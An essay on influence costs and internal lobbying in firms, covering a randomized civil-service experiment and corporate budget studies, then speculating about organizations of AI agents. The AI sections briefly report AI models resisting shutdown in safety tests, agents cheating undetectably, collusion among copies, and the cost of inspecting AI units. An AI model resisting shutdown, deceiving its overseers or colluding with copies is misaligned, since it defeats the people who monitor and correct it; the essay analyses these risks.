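Grossman and Hart's property-rights theory of the firm starts from the fact that contracts can't cover everything. The owner of an asset decides whatever the contracts leave open. Hart and Holmstrom (2002) explain in *Theory of firm scope* that this gives the owner a stronger position in later bargaining, and so a better reason to invest in the relationship beforehand. Ownership should therefore go to whoever makes the most important investments. The drawback of a merger is that people in the acquired firm lose this protection and show less initiative.

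Gibbons gives the example of Johnson & Johnson, a drug company made up of hundreds of operating companies. Headquarters decides what each one is responsible for. Employees of the company that sells Tylenol, a painkiller, might work hard on a version with codeine, only to learn that headquarters has given the product to another unit. If they expect this, they may not develop it at all.

The standard property-rights model assumes that people bargain efficiently once they know the facts, so it leaves out wasteful lobbying. Milgrom and Roberts object that it also neglects income. A person's incentives depend on pay as well as on the right to make decisions, and owning an asset doesn't fully determine the income of its owner or of anyone else.

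Gibbons describes another theory, associated with Bengt Holmström and Milgrom, that focuses on pay. A contractor who owns a truck profits from looking after it, so a customer may have to pay well for each delivery to keep the contractor from putting the truck's upkeep first. An employee who drives the company's truck has no such reason to neglect deliveries, and a large bonus for fast ones might encourage careless driving. Firms may therefore offer weaker incentives than markets even if nobody lobbies for equal pay.

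The theories can all be partly right, and several of them fit Houston Oil. Its explorationists may have left because Tenneco could now cut their bonuses after they had found the oil, as property-rights theory would suggest. They may have left because large companies generally offer smaller bonuses, or because other divisions lobbied against their special treatment. We can't tell which from the number who resigned. Records of who asked Tenneco to change Houston's pay, and of how much time managers spent arguing about it, would be better evidence.

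## Evidence from civil servants and company budgets

Organizations rarely keep records of who lobbied whom, and the people involved have good reason not to leave any, so for a long time economists had little evidence beyond anecdotes and case studies. In *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, de Janvry, He and colleagues (2023) explain why this evidence is hard to gather. Employees hide their efforts to please a boss because colleagues would think badly of them. Their motives are also hard to read, since someone who stays late for the boss may want a better evaluation or may just be hardworking. Even an observer who could identify every lobbyist wouldn't know how much harm the lobbying did, because people who lobby a lot may differ from their colleagues in other ways. To measure the harm, researchers have to change the incentive to lobby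 for some employees and not others, for reasons unrelated to the employees themselves.

### An experiment with two supervisors

De Janvry and colleagues studied a Chinese programme that hires more than 30,000 college graduates a year for two-year jobs in rural townships, as government clerks, primary school teachers and clinic nurses. Most want a permanent post afterwards, and about 40 percent get one. The work of a clerk or an art teacher is hard to measure, so the decision depends on a supervisor's opinion.

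Each graduate has two supervisors of equal rank, a party leader and an administrative leader, whose responsibilities overlap. Both assign work, but only one evaluates the graduate, who normally knows which one. A graduate can try to win favor with the evaluating supervisor by working harder on that supervisor's projects, or by making tea, running errands and picking up the supervisor's children from school.

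In September 2017 the researchers randomly chose which of a graduate's two supervisors would be the evaluator, for each of the 3,785 graduates employed by two provinces. They immediately told two thirds of the graduates who their evaluator was. They told the other third that it could be either supervisor and that they would find out only at the end. They didn't tell any of the supervisors who the evaluator was. In June 2018 they collected ratings of each graduate from both supervisors and up to five colleagues in the same office, although only the evaluator's opinion would count. Because the choice was random, the two supervisors should have rated a graduate equally well on average, unless the graduate treated them differently.

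In the model behind the experiment, graduates divide their time among shared work that both supervisors value (*X*), tasks that only one supervisor assigns or sees (*x*), and personal favours (*u*). If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the chances that each supervisor's opinion will count, a graduate gains

α*X* + *s*₁(*x*₁ + *u*₁) + *s*₂(*x*₂ + *u*₂),

minus the cost of effort. Here α is the weight that supervisors give to shared work compared with special attention to themselves. A graduate who knows the evaluator's name gets full credit for time spent on that supervisor and none for time spent on the other. For a graduate who doesn't know, time spent on either supervisor has only an even chance of counting, while shared work still counts in full.

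Suppose a graduate has 45 hours a week, α is 1, and the cost of each kind of activity is the square of the hours spent on it, divided by 60. A graduate who knows the name spends 15 hours on each kind. One who doesn't spends 25 hours on shared work, 10 on the supervisors' own tasks and 10 on favours. Hiding the name therefore raises useful work, which includes the supervisors' tasks, from 30 hours to 35.

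### What hiding the name changed

When graduates knew who would evaluate them, the evaluator rated them 0.31 points higher on a seven-point scale (0.24 standard deviations) than the other supervisor did. When they didn't know, the gap disappeared.

Graduates who didn't know the name also seem to have done better work. The last column of the table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the effects, calculated from the study's standard errors.

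| Outcome | Average | Change from hiding the name | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' rating (1 to 7) | 5.23 | +0.22 | 0.15 to 0.29 |
| Evaluator's rating (1 to 7) | 5.19 | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Other supervisor's rating (1 to 7) | 5.11 | +0.22 | 0.10 to 0.33 |
| Monthly pay, all graduates (yuan) | 2,104 | +49 | 5 to 93 |
| Monthly pay, nurses (yuan) | 1,852 | +116 | −6 to 237 |
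| Share who got a permanent post | 45% | +1 point | −3 to 6 points |

The rise of 0.217 points in colleagues' ratings is about as large as the gap between graduates of four-year colleges and those of three-year community colleges. Most of these colleagues already had permanent posts, so they weren't competing with the graduates, and the graduates had little reason to court them. The colleagues were generous, though, and about 71 percent said yes when asked whether a graduate ranked in the top tenth of the organization. Such answers can't be taken literally, but colleagues in both groups were presumably equally generous, so comparing the groups is still informative.

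Pay depends less on anyone's opinion, because bonuses reward things like attendance and overtime, though some offices set their own criteria. Graduates who didn't know the evaluator's name earned 2.3 percent more. For nurses the difference was 6.2 percent, equal to the pay for nearly six extra night shifts a month, but that estimate is based on only 193 nurses, and the true difference could plausibly be zero.

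Each extra point from the evaluator went with a 7-percentage-point higher chance of a permanent post, while the other supervisor's rating made no clear difference. By that estimate, the 0.31-point advantage raised a graduate's chance by about 2 percentage points. Hiding the name didn't noticeably change how many graduates got permanent posts, which makes sense because the evaluators' own ratings hardly changed.

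### Extra work or flattery

The experiment provides much better evidence of extra effort on the evaluator's tasks than of personal favours. Graduates who knew the evaluator's name said that 3 percentage points more of their tasks came from that supervisor, and they were 7 points more likely to say that their most important task did. They also said they had improved more in the areas the evaluator considered important.

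As the theory predicts, none of these differences appeared among graduates who didn't know the name. Evaluators also didn't report assigning more tasks than the other supervisors, so the graduates probably chose where to put their effort. The differences are modest and depend on the graduates' own accounts, but all three go in the same direction. A joint test of the three falls slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

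The researchers couldn't observe flattery, so their evidence for it is indirect. On average 15 percent of graduates named their relationship with their supervisors as the hardest part of the job. Hiding the evaluator's name lowered this by 3 percentage points but didn't change how many named their relationship with colleagues. Graduates who didn't know the name were also slightly more likely to say that hard work pays off. These answers could mean that they were doing fewer favours, or that a supervisor with sole power over a graduate's career is more stressful to deal with. De Janvry and colleagues call this evidence suggestive and take no position on how common flattery was.

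Comparing evaluators by home county helps distinguish lobbying from favouritism. When graduates knew the evaluator's name, evaluators from the same county as the graduate gave ratings 0.19 points higher than other evaluators. This advantage disappeared when the name was hidden. Evaluators who favoured people from home without being lobbied would have done so in both groups, so the difference probably comes from graduates finding it easier to win over someone from home. The evaluator's sex, education and party role made no clear difference.

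The reason performance improved remains uncertain. In the model, an hour on the evaluator's tasks is worth as much to the organization as an hour of shared work, so output can rise only if graduates do fewer favours. In the 45-hour example, favours fall by five hours and useful work rises by five. But the researchers couldn't see favours. Performance may instead have improved because the evaluator's pet projects were less useful than shared work. Colleagues may also have rated graduates higher partly because they see more of the shared work, although this wouldn't explain the larger bonuses.

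### Missing graduates and other explanations

The researchers lost 929 graduates, or 24.5 percent of the sample, before the final survey. Most were lost because they or a supervisor had moved to another post, which ended the relationship under study. Others had left for graduate school or a regular civil service job. Graduates were no more likely to drop out of one group than the other, and those who dropped out were similar in both groups. A difference could have biased the results, for example if hiding the name had driven weaker graduates away.

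De Janvry and colleagues also calculated Lee bounds, which show how far an estimate could move if the people who stayed in the two groups weren't comparable. The main results held, though the pay estimates became less certain. Only 1,940 graduates, about half the original number, had complete ratings from both supervisors.

The gap between the two supervisors' ratings doesn't seem to arise because evaluators learned of their role from the graduates and then paid them more attention or asked for favours. In the group with known evaluators, 65.5 percent of supervisors didn't know whether they had been chosen until they had finished their ratings, and the gap was almost the same whether they knew or not. Evaluators also didn't hear more about the graduates' performance from colleagues, the other supervisor or the graduates themselves.

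Discouragement can't explain much of the result, though some graduates might have given up after learning that a hostile supervisor would judge them. Before the draw, the researchers had asked each graduate which supervisor they would prefer. Graduates who didn't know their evaluator still did better than those who knew they had their preferred one, and by a similar margin. They probably didn't do better simply by flattering both supervisors, since that wouldn't have earned them better ratings from colleagues or higher bonuses.

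### Hiding the evaluator as a remedy

Keeping the evaluator's name secret costs almost nothing, and the government still gets the same kind of opinion and uses it in the same way. Promotion by seniority, by contrast, reduces lobbying by ignoring what supervisors know. Secrecy should also be easier to maintain than a promise to disregard credentials, because an employer has little to gain from revealing an evaluator's name early.

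In the model, openly averaging both supervisors' ratings would give graduates the same incentives as a secret draw between the two, because each opinion would have half the weight in either case. The government had avoided collecting two official evaluations because sharp disagreement between supervisors might cause political or legal trouble. A secret draw produces only one evaluation but still leads graduates to divide their attention between both supervisors.

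The method needs at least two people who can judge the employee about equally well. De Janvry and colleagues note that if one supervisor is a much better judge, it may be better to appoint that person openly. The two also have to want somewhat different things, because hiding the evaluator's name won't discourage a favour that pleases both. The experiment lasted less than a year and involved junior staff with unusually strong reasons to please, so it leaves open whether employees would eventually find ways to court everyone who might judge them.

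Two other studies that de Janvry and colleagues cite are consistent with this but are weaker evidence on influence. At a Chinese newspaper, reporters did better work when mid-level and top editors both made editorial decisions. In Nigeria's civil service, offices that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed fewer public projects, especially where officials were more experienced. Experienced officials may have learned how to please whoever monitors them, but the offices may also have differed in other ways.

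### Padded budgets

Companies don't assign control of divisions' budgets at random, so researchers have had to rely on surveys, internal accounts and changes of management. For *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* (2024), Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes sent a questionnaire in 2010 to the chief financial officers of 992 diversified companies in Western Europe. The 115 who replied said that wasteful attempts to attract capital were particularly common, as was empire building, in which managers expand their divisions for their own benefit. Many said that divisions biased their forecasts to win a larger share of the budget.

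Companies try to correct for this by raising hurdle rates and tying division managers' pay to the whole firm's results. Yet on average about 40 percent of capital spending needs no explicit approval from headquarters. These answers are good evidence that finance chiefs see lobbying as a problem, but they don't measure how much lobbying occurs, and the people being lobbied may not notice the most effective attempts.

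For *Opening the Black Box* (2010), Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner obtained five years of internal accounts from a conglomerate with more than 100,000 employees and 20 business units. Its budget talks began each January and ended in October or November. Even so, units spent less than their approved budgets 83 percent of the time, which Glaser and colleagues interpret as deliberate padding. Delays and optimism may explain some of the underspending, since the units also overestimated their sales.

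More powerful unit heads didn't receive noticeably larger planned budgets, once the researchers allowed for growth and profitability. Glaser and colleagues think the company's formal procedure limited the effect of power at this stage. That is plausible, but if all unit heads pad their requests, comparing the powerful with the less powerful won't reveal the padding. The procedure may have stopped unit heads from gaining at each other's expense, but it may not have saved them much time.

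### Who gets unexpected money

Padding helps a unit when unplanned money arrives, because a unit with an unused allowance can usually spend more without exceeding its budget. During the period that Glaser and colleagues studied, headquarters sold eight large stakes in other companies. The sales took place in six quarters and brought in an average of €938 million in each of those quarters. Most of the businesses sold were unrelated to the units' own, and the company wasn't short of cash, so it hadn't sold the stakes to pay for the units' projects.

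Investment by the units rose by about 41 percent in a typical windfall quarter. The researchers compared units using several indices of their heads' power, including one based on the head's tenure and seniority at the company. A unit a quarter of the way up this index raised its investment by 2 percent, while one three quarters of the way up raised it by 39 percent. Other indices used factors such as sharing a native language or university with the chief executive, having lunch with the head of the division, and visiting headquarters to say hello. These gave similar results, although the survey behind some of them reached only 20 of the 43 unit heads.

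Some managers told the researchers that approval was easier to get in these quarters, and that if one unit didn't use the money, another would. That gives every unit head a reason to ask for it. The results also fit the theory's emphasis on discretion, because power had little visible effect on budgets set by a long formal procedure but a large effect on money that headquarters handed out quickly.

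Evidence from many companies supports the same conclusion. In *Divisional Managers and Internal Capital Markets*, Duchin and Sosyura (2012) recorded whether division managers at large American companies in the S&P 500 index knew their chief executive from an earlier job, a university or a non-profit organization. Managers who did received 9.2 percent more capital, or about $5.3 million a year. Seniority and a seat on the board had no significant effect.

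To test whether well-connected managers got more capital because they ran better divisions, Duchin and Sosyura looked at managers who stayed in the same division when a new chief executive took over. The turnover changed the managers' connections, and their budgets changed too. This effect was about twice as large as the advantage that connected managers gained from being appointed to divisions with more capital. Lasting differences in the quality of managers or divisions can't explain these budget changes.

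### Lobbying, favouritism or better information

A connected manager may receive more money because the manager lobbied for it, because the chief executive favours a friend without being asked, or because the chief executive has better information about someone familiar. Only the lobbying is an influence cost, and better information should improve the allocation. None of the company studies observed managers asking for money, so each has to distinguish these explanations by their consequences.

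Glaser and colleagues found that the conglomerate's units with powerful heads didn't grow faster, and that power still mattered after they allowed for signs of ability, such as a degree from an elite university or a directorship at another company. The published version, *Opening the black box* (2013), reports that the powerful managers overinvested after windfalls and that their units later performed worse and were less productive. These results make better information an unlikely explanation, at least in this company. They don't separate lobbying from favouritism, because an executive who favoured old friends without being lobbied could produce the same figures.

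Duchin and Sosyura find that connections are associated with less efficient investment at companies with weak governance, where shareholders and directors have less control over executives. This is what we would expect if the extra money were a favour. But connections are associated with more efficient investment at companies where executives at headquarters find it hard to learn about the divisions, which suggests that they trust or understand familiar managers better. The 9.2 percent average therefore seems to combine harmful and useful allocations, and the study doesn't show how much of either began with lobbying.

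Better information seems to matter more in the bank group that Cremers, Huang and Sautner (2009) studied in *Internal Capital Markets and Corporate Politics in a Banking Group*. Its 181 local banks jointly own their headquarters, their only source of funds beyond local deposits and retained profits. The group allotted each bank between one and ten votes decades ago, and these don't exactly match the banks' ownership shares. The researchers measured a bank's influence by dividing its share of the votes by its share of the ownership. For example, a bank with 7 of the 1,165 votes has 0.6 percent of them, so if it owns 0.3 percent of headquarters, its influence is 2.

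Banks with more influence received more money. An increase of one standard deviation in influence went with extra funds worth about 6 percent of a bank's assets, while the average bank received a net 19 percent. To find out why, Cremers and colleagues looked at what banks did when local deposits grew. More influential banks increased their lending less, whereas the researchers expected that an influential manager who wanted a bigger bank would keep the new money and lend more. When deposit growth was 3.8 percentage points higher, a bank with an influence of 0.5 increased its lending by an extra 0.79 percent and a bank with an influence of 1 by an extra 0.49 percent. A bank with an influence of 2 reduced its lending by 0.11 percent.

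Cremers and colleagues conclude that influential banks can explain their opportunities to headquarters and get funds when they have good borrowers, so they don't need to rush to lend when deposits come in. The effect was stronger for distant banks and for business loans, which headquarters finds harder to judge than mortgages. But an empire builder who could get plenty of money from headquarters might also ignore local deposits. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that influence helps information reach headquarters. Votes also measure a bank's power rather than its lobbying effort, so a bank could benefit from them without lobbying.

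This group also had a windfall, when a foreign company took over a major rival in 2007 and customers moved their deposits to the group's local banks. Influence then had less effect on lending, whereas at the conglomerate power had more effect after a windfall. This may be because the conglomerate's money went to headquarters, which had to decide how to share it, while the new deposits went straight to the local banks, which then needed headquarters less.

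Other researchers look for signs of lobbying in how companies invest. Wulf (2009), in *Influence and inefficiency in the internal capital market*, models a headquarters that can use managers' reports, which may be distorted, or public indicators, which are undistorted but imprecise. One such indicator is Tobin's Q, the market value of a business divided by the cost of replacing its assets. In the model, headquarters may commit to basing investment too much on public indicators and too little on managers' reports, particularly when managers own shares in the company and so lose more by distorting information. Wulf notes that earlier evidence fits this prediction. But a headquarters that simply trusted the market would invest in a similar way, so the pattern alone can't establish that managers lobby.

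### What nobody has measured

Nobody seems to have measured the share of working time or output that organizations lose to influence activity. The civil-service experiment comes closest, but it measures only the benefit of one remedy. In the 45-hour example, a graduate who knows the evaluator's name spends 15 hours a week on favours, and hiding the name recovers only five of those hours. The performance gain measured in the experiment could be a small part of the total loss or most of it. The 2.3 percent rise in pay doesn't measure output, because bonuses cover only some of what the graduates do.

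The company studies measure money but not time. Even for money, the size of a transfer is a poor guide to the loss, which depends on what the projects return. If an extra $5.3 million goes to projects that return 8 percent when others would have returned 12 percent, the company loses $212,000 a year. If the connected manager has the better projects, the company gains. Time is harder to assess because planning and lobbying happen in the same meetings. Glaser and colleagues quote Michael Jensen's remark that budgeting often takes up six months of management time, but that is a description rather than a measurement, and some of that time surely produces useful plans.

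The cost of prevention is harder still to measure. To calculate it, researchers would need to know which projects a hurdle rate kept managers from proposing, or how a more talented person would have done in a job that went to the most senior candidate. Company accounts contain neither. Researchers could start by randomly changing who decides on budgets in some divisions, then recording how managers spend their time and how the projects turn out.

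## What would remain of internal politics if AI units shared one goal

People lobby when a decision will affect them personally and whoever makes it can't commit to ignoring them. They also often know or do things that headquarters can't see. An organization made of AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision) might lack all these conditions. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) suggest that the obstacles that keep firms from growing without limit seem "intrinsic to humans but not to AI".

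### Stakes, secrets and discretion

Whether an AI unit has a stake in a decision depends on what its training and instructions lead it to pursue. It has no salary or career, and loses nothing by moving to another department. But if its training rewards it for finishing its own project, it gains from winning machines for it, much as a division head does. Hadfield and Koh note that most people dislike work, while developers can in principle design an agent's rewards so that it doesn't shirk. They also mention safety tests in which AI models resisted being shut down.

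Private information might be easier to remove, because headquarters could keep a record of everything a unit reads, writes and does. In the earlier focus-group example, the supplier slants the questions because the seller can only estimate the slant. A seller who could read the supplier's records would correct for the actual slant, and the supplier would gain nothing by slanting the questions.

Open records wouldn't stop the contest for promotion described earlier, because the employees took their management courses openly. AI units competing for larger roles could similarly waste computing time building credentials.

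Software might also help headquarters commit itself. Hadfield and Koh describe research on programs that read each other's source code before they act. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they cooperated. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs can cooperate even if they play only once. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise betrays. A player who instead submits a program that betrays gains nothing, because the other program detects the difference and betrays too.

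Headquarters could similarly publish the program that chooses who gets a better job, so that units could confirm that it counts only their current output. The units would also have to know that headquarters will use this program and can't replace it at the last minute. Hadfield and Koh observe that an agent might gain an advantage by choosing not to store new data. Headquarters could likewise choose never to store candidates' credentials, so that it couldn't use them when making the decision.

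Both methods are rigid, so they would sometimes promote the wrong candidate. A goal shared by every unit would be better, because headquarters could keep its discretion and listen to everyone. In Powell's model, nobody lobbies when disagreement is zero, no matter how important the decision is or how much weight headquarters gives to the evidence.

### Copies of a trusted worker

The simplest proposal for getting many workers to share a goal is to copy one worker. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers emulations, which are software that would reproduce the behaviour of a particular human brain. An owner could save an emulation's state and study copies of it through psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. Once the owner found a version with trustworthy motives, they could make as many copies as they needed.

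Shulman uses the word "superorganism" for a group of emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Any number of these copies could act together without courts or contracts to enforce their agreements. Experience might change their values, so each would work only briefly, then accept deletion and be replaced by a fresh copy of the same saved state.

Emulations would start with human feelings about survival, so this plan depends on finding people who would accept such terms. Shulman thinks some would, and compares them to soldiers willing to die for their country. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument to intelligent software in general, which might not start with those feelings.

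In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies would plan products, review code and answer customers, and a central version would absorb what they learned.

Patel writes that this firm would have "no principal-agent problem". That is the economists' term for the difficulty of getting one person to act in another's interest. A manager who wanted more machines would be asking another copy with the same aims and similar judgment, so exaggerating the need would only make the firm's decisions worse by the manager's own standards. Patel was only 25 percent sure that the essay roughly described how such firms would work.

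### What a team still pays for

Economists have a theory of organizations whose members want the same thing. Marschak gave an early version in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) and later developed it with Roy Radner. Radner (2018) defines a team as a group of decision makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may have different information.

Members of a team have no reason to mislead each other. Headquarters already pursues the common goal, so a false report can only lead it to a worse decision. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a division that shares headquarters' goal can credibly report exactly what it needs.

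Suppose headquarters can give a block of GPUs to one of two units for a day. Each unit's job is equally likely to be worth $20,000 or $100,000, and only that unit knows which. If headquarters chooses blindly, it gets $60,000 on average. If the first unit reports its job's value truthfully, headquarters can give it the GPUs when the job is worth $100,000 and give them to the second unit otherwise, which raises the average to $80,000.

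Headquarters doesn't need a report from the second unit. If the first unit's job is worth only $20,000, the second unit's job is worth at least as much, so headquarters can safely choose the second job. The table shows what happens when communication has costs.

| How headquarters decides | Average value after costs |
|---|---|
| Without asking | $60,000 |
| One free, immediate and accurate report | $80,000 |
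| One report that costs $4,000 | $76,000 |
| Two reports that cost $4,000 each | $72,000 |
| One $4,000 report, and waiting loses 5 percent of the job's value | $72,000 |
| The same, and headquarters misreads one report in ten | $68,200 |

In the last row, the team earns $11,800 less than it would with free and perfect communication, even though nobody lobbies. If each unit cared only about its own job, it would always claim to need the GPUs for a $100,000 job. Headquarters would learn nothing from these claims and would get $60,000, or less if it paid for the reports. With these costs, sharing a goal is therefore worth at least $8,200.

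Larger teams also have to decide who should know what. *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams* (Arrow and Radner, 1979) studies a team in which one manager divides resources among many processes, each with its own manager who makes a local decision. In one arrangement it compares, the resource manager has full information, while each process manager knows only about one process.

Groups of AI agents also have costs of this kind. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) lists computing, delay, handoffs between agents, details lost in summaries, shifts in meaning, checking and governance. By this account, dividing work among more agents is worthwhile only if the benefits, such as specialization or parallel search, exceed these costs.

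Copies are also likely to make the same mistakes, as Hadfield and Koh point out. Suppose each reviewer misjudges one project in ten. If three reviewers make their mistakes independently, the majority will be wrong 2.8 percent of the time. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong 10 percent of the time. A headquarters that treated the copies' agreement as independent confirmation would be too confident, even though the copies were all honest.

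### Whether copies keep the same goal

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson disputes Shulman's argument. He observes that people and other organisms share values much more closely in small groups than in large ones. The parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, and their values may change as they do. Finding and removing these differences may take a lot of resources. Hanson also thinks that units with identical values could still coordinate poorly, and that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits Shulman expects from superorganisms.

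Replacing copies regularly would limit such changes, but each replacement would lose what the previous copy had learned. A copy that needs 10 hours to learn a job spends a quarter of its time learning if it is replaced after 40 hours, and half if it is replaced after 20. Shulman suggests saving a new version after it has learned the job. But learning the job may also have changed its values, so the owner would have to test it again.

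Hanson doubts that it will be easy to combine what differently adapted copies have learned. A single version that does every job fairly well may be much worse at each one than a specialist. Patel expects the central AI to absorb the copies' knowledge through summaries or direct changes to the model. If that works, replacing copies often will be less wasteful. Hanson and Shulman argue mainly from evolution and human groups, and neither measures how far copied software drifts.

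Exact copies can also want different things from the start. If a unit's goal is to finish its own project as soon as possible, two copies with different projects would compete for the same machines, even though their goals are worded identically. Shulman discusses a similar case, in which an emulation cares only about its own future selves. If it cares equally about two copies it is going to make, it would want them to care equally about each other, and so would have reason to change their values.

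Different instructions can also lead copies to pursue different aims. If headquarters tells one copy to cut costs and another to raise sales, they may recommend different budgets even when they have the same facts. To keep them working as a team, headquarters would have to make clear that both instructions serve a common goal and explain how to weigh one against the other.

Loyalty among copies might cause trouble in a firm that employed several kinds of copies. Hanson expects firms of emulations to watch for nepotism by clans of copies, whose members would have even stronger reasons than human relatives to favour one another. A clan's members might share a goal with each other but not with headquarters.

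### Whether inspection can replace trust

If headquarters can't be sure that units share its goal, it might inspect their records. Suppose checking a unit's work takes a tenth as much computing as doing it. A firm with 1,000 units would need 100 inspectors, 10 more to check the inspectors, and one to check those 10. Inspection would add about 11 percent to computing costs, and the percentage would stay about the same as the firm grew.

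The cost grows faster if inspectors have to compare units' records with each other, for example to find a fact that one unit knew but left out of its report to another. A thousand units form 499,500 pairs, and 2,000 units form about four times as many. In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) similarly distinguish checking work against reusable tests from checking whether work from different providers fits together. They argue that organizations can divide work among many specialized AI agents only if the cost of checking a task grows more slowly than the number of providers.

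Headquarters could save money by checking a random tenth of the records, which would reveal widespread problems but miss many individual ones. With people, the risk of punishment can make up for infrequent checks, but an AI unit with no career to lose may not respond to that risk. If it does respond, it has a personal stake after all.

Inspectors may also read everything without understanding it. Hadfield and Koh warn that AI agents might cheat in ways people can't detect. An AI inspector could check more because it works faster, but if it is a copy of the unit it inspects, it might miss the same problems. Legal scholars still take these difficulties seriously. For example, Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) analyses AI agents using the economic theory of principal-agent problems and the law of agency.

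### How large firms might become

If AI units shared one goal, headquarters could come much closer to Williamson's selective intervention, because helping one unit wouldn't prompt the others to prepare cases for special treatment. Headquarters could also drop rules that exist only to limit lobbying, such as some hurdle rates, because it would have no reason to suspect divisions of exaggerating their forecasts.

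Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge or split. In the model, as AI makes it cheaper to keep different capabilities in one firm, and as similar capabilities become valuable in different markets, the economy suddenly shifts from many specialized firms to a few large ones that operate across industries.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, also predict larger firms, using the property-rights theory. In their example of a café chain, central ownership gives local managers less reason to learn their neighbourhood's tastes but makes it easier to coordinate the cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI favours central ownership by turning local knowledge into data that headquarters can obtain, and by letting headquarters process more of it. In their model, central ownership is certain to be better when

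λ > (*N* / *K*) · (1 + α(*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1)).

*N* is the number of local units, and *K* is how many of them headquarters can coordinate. λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of extra effort, and α is the share of that value a manager could get without headquarters. With ten cafés and an α of 0.2, λ must exceed 2.49 if headquarters can coordinate five cafés, but only 1.24 if it can coordinate all ten.

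Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite the cookie chain Mrs. Fields, which was already using a central computer system in the 1980s to decide when stores should bake and when they should hand out free samples. Their model leaves out lobbying. But AI managers that shared headquarters' goal wouldn't need ownership to motivate them, which would strengthen the case for central control. Some decisions would still have to be made locally, such as those of a Mars rover that can't wait for instructions from Earth.

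AI may also make markets cheaper to use, which would favour smaller firms. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to find prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) also gives the lower cost of using markets as a reason to move work outside the firm, but adds that someone must still be prepared to defend the results.

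Klein and Wieczorek, who founded a company that builds infrastructure for such systems, predict many small, specialized suppliers in fields where knowledge changes quickly. If they all follow a common technical standard, 100 suppliers need only 100 connections to it, instead of up to 4,950 with each other.

By Coase's reasoning, the size of firms depends on whether the cost of managing work inside a firm falls further than the cost of arranging it with outside suppliers. Suppose a task costs $10 to manage inside a firm and $12 to arrange with an outside supplier. If AI lowers these costs to $6 and $3, the firm should buy the work from outside, even if it no longer has any internal politics.

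Patel expects much larger firms but doubts that one firm will necessarily take over the economy. A company needs profits and losses as an outside test of its internal plans, and one that grows too large may lose touch with its markets. Patel also thinks the principal-agent problem between managers and shareholders would get worse, because the AI managers would know nearly everything about the firm while the shareholders would know almost nothing.

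People inside the firm could still lobby. *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* (Bryan 2025), a comment on Hadfield and Koh, gives the example of an AI agent that chooses a part for a car maker. The agent needs information from employees whose careers depend on its choice, and a worker might hide how much the new part would raise productivity. Citing Milgrom and Roberts, Bryan expects these people, "or even agents with other goals", to try to influence the agent.

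A firm run entirely by AI units with one goal would avoid lobbying among those units, but somebody would still have to choose the goal. Because the choice would affect every later decision, owners, executives and customers would have strong reasons to lobby whoever made it.

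## How local objectives and differing beliefs could bring lobbying back

A developer who wants every AI unit to pursue the organization's goal still has to train and instruct the units. Many teams of AI agents are copies of one model with different prompts. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will rely less on prompts and more on joint training, so training rewards will shape what each unit pursues. For practical reasons, those rewards often depend on a unit's own work. This gives the unit a local objective, its own measure of success, which can diverge from the organization's goal. Units with local objectives can disagree with headquarters about what to do, and so can units with different beliefs about the facts.

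### Why designers give units their own measures

Reinforcement learning trains a model by strengthening behaviour that earns a high reward. If a team gets one reward for its joint result, the developer can't easily tell which unit earned it. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes this credit assignment problem as the central obstacle to training teams from a single final reward.

Suppose a reward is the sum of contributions from 100 units, and those contributions vary independently and by the same amount. Each unit's contribution explains only 1 percent of the variation in the reward. When one unit improves its contribution, the reward will often fall anyway because of what the other 99 did. The number of runs needed to detect the improvement grows roughly in proportion to the number of units.

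A shared reward also does little to correct idleness. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) points out that two agents with a shared reward get the same learning signal even when one contributes little or does harm. If an AI unit does nothing while its teammates succeed, training reinforces doing nothing, so the unit can become idle without disliking work. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) examined a jointly trained pair in which the agent responsible for the reasoning often left its steps blank.

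Designers have other reasons to use local measures. A unit can take in only so much text at once, so it may be unable to judge how its choices affect the whole firm. But it can follow an instruction to fix failing tests and check whether it has succeeded. Human organizations similarly divide a large aim into subgoals, which gives each specialist less to attend to. *Attention and organizations* (Jonaityte and Warglien) describes this benefit but also cites evidence that workers on piece rates are less likely to help their colleagues.

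In principle, designers can give each unit its own score without giving it a different goal. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes difference rewards, which pay each agent for its marginal contribution. That contribution is the team's result minus what the result would have been without the agent. The agent can't change the second figure, so anything it does to raise its reward raises the team's result by the same amount.

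It is difficult to find out what would have happened otherwise. *The Trace Is the State* proposes rerunning the team from a given message, which assigns credit accurately but can take a lot of computing. The AI company Moonshot reports that its Kimi K2.5 system coordinates up to 100 sub-agents over as many as 1,500 steps. Rerunning the team once from every step of a 1,500-step run would take about as much computing as 750 full runs. Developers can use estimates that need less computing, but training may then strengthen behaviour that exploits the estimates' errors.

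### Rewards for a unit's own results

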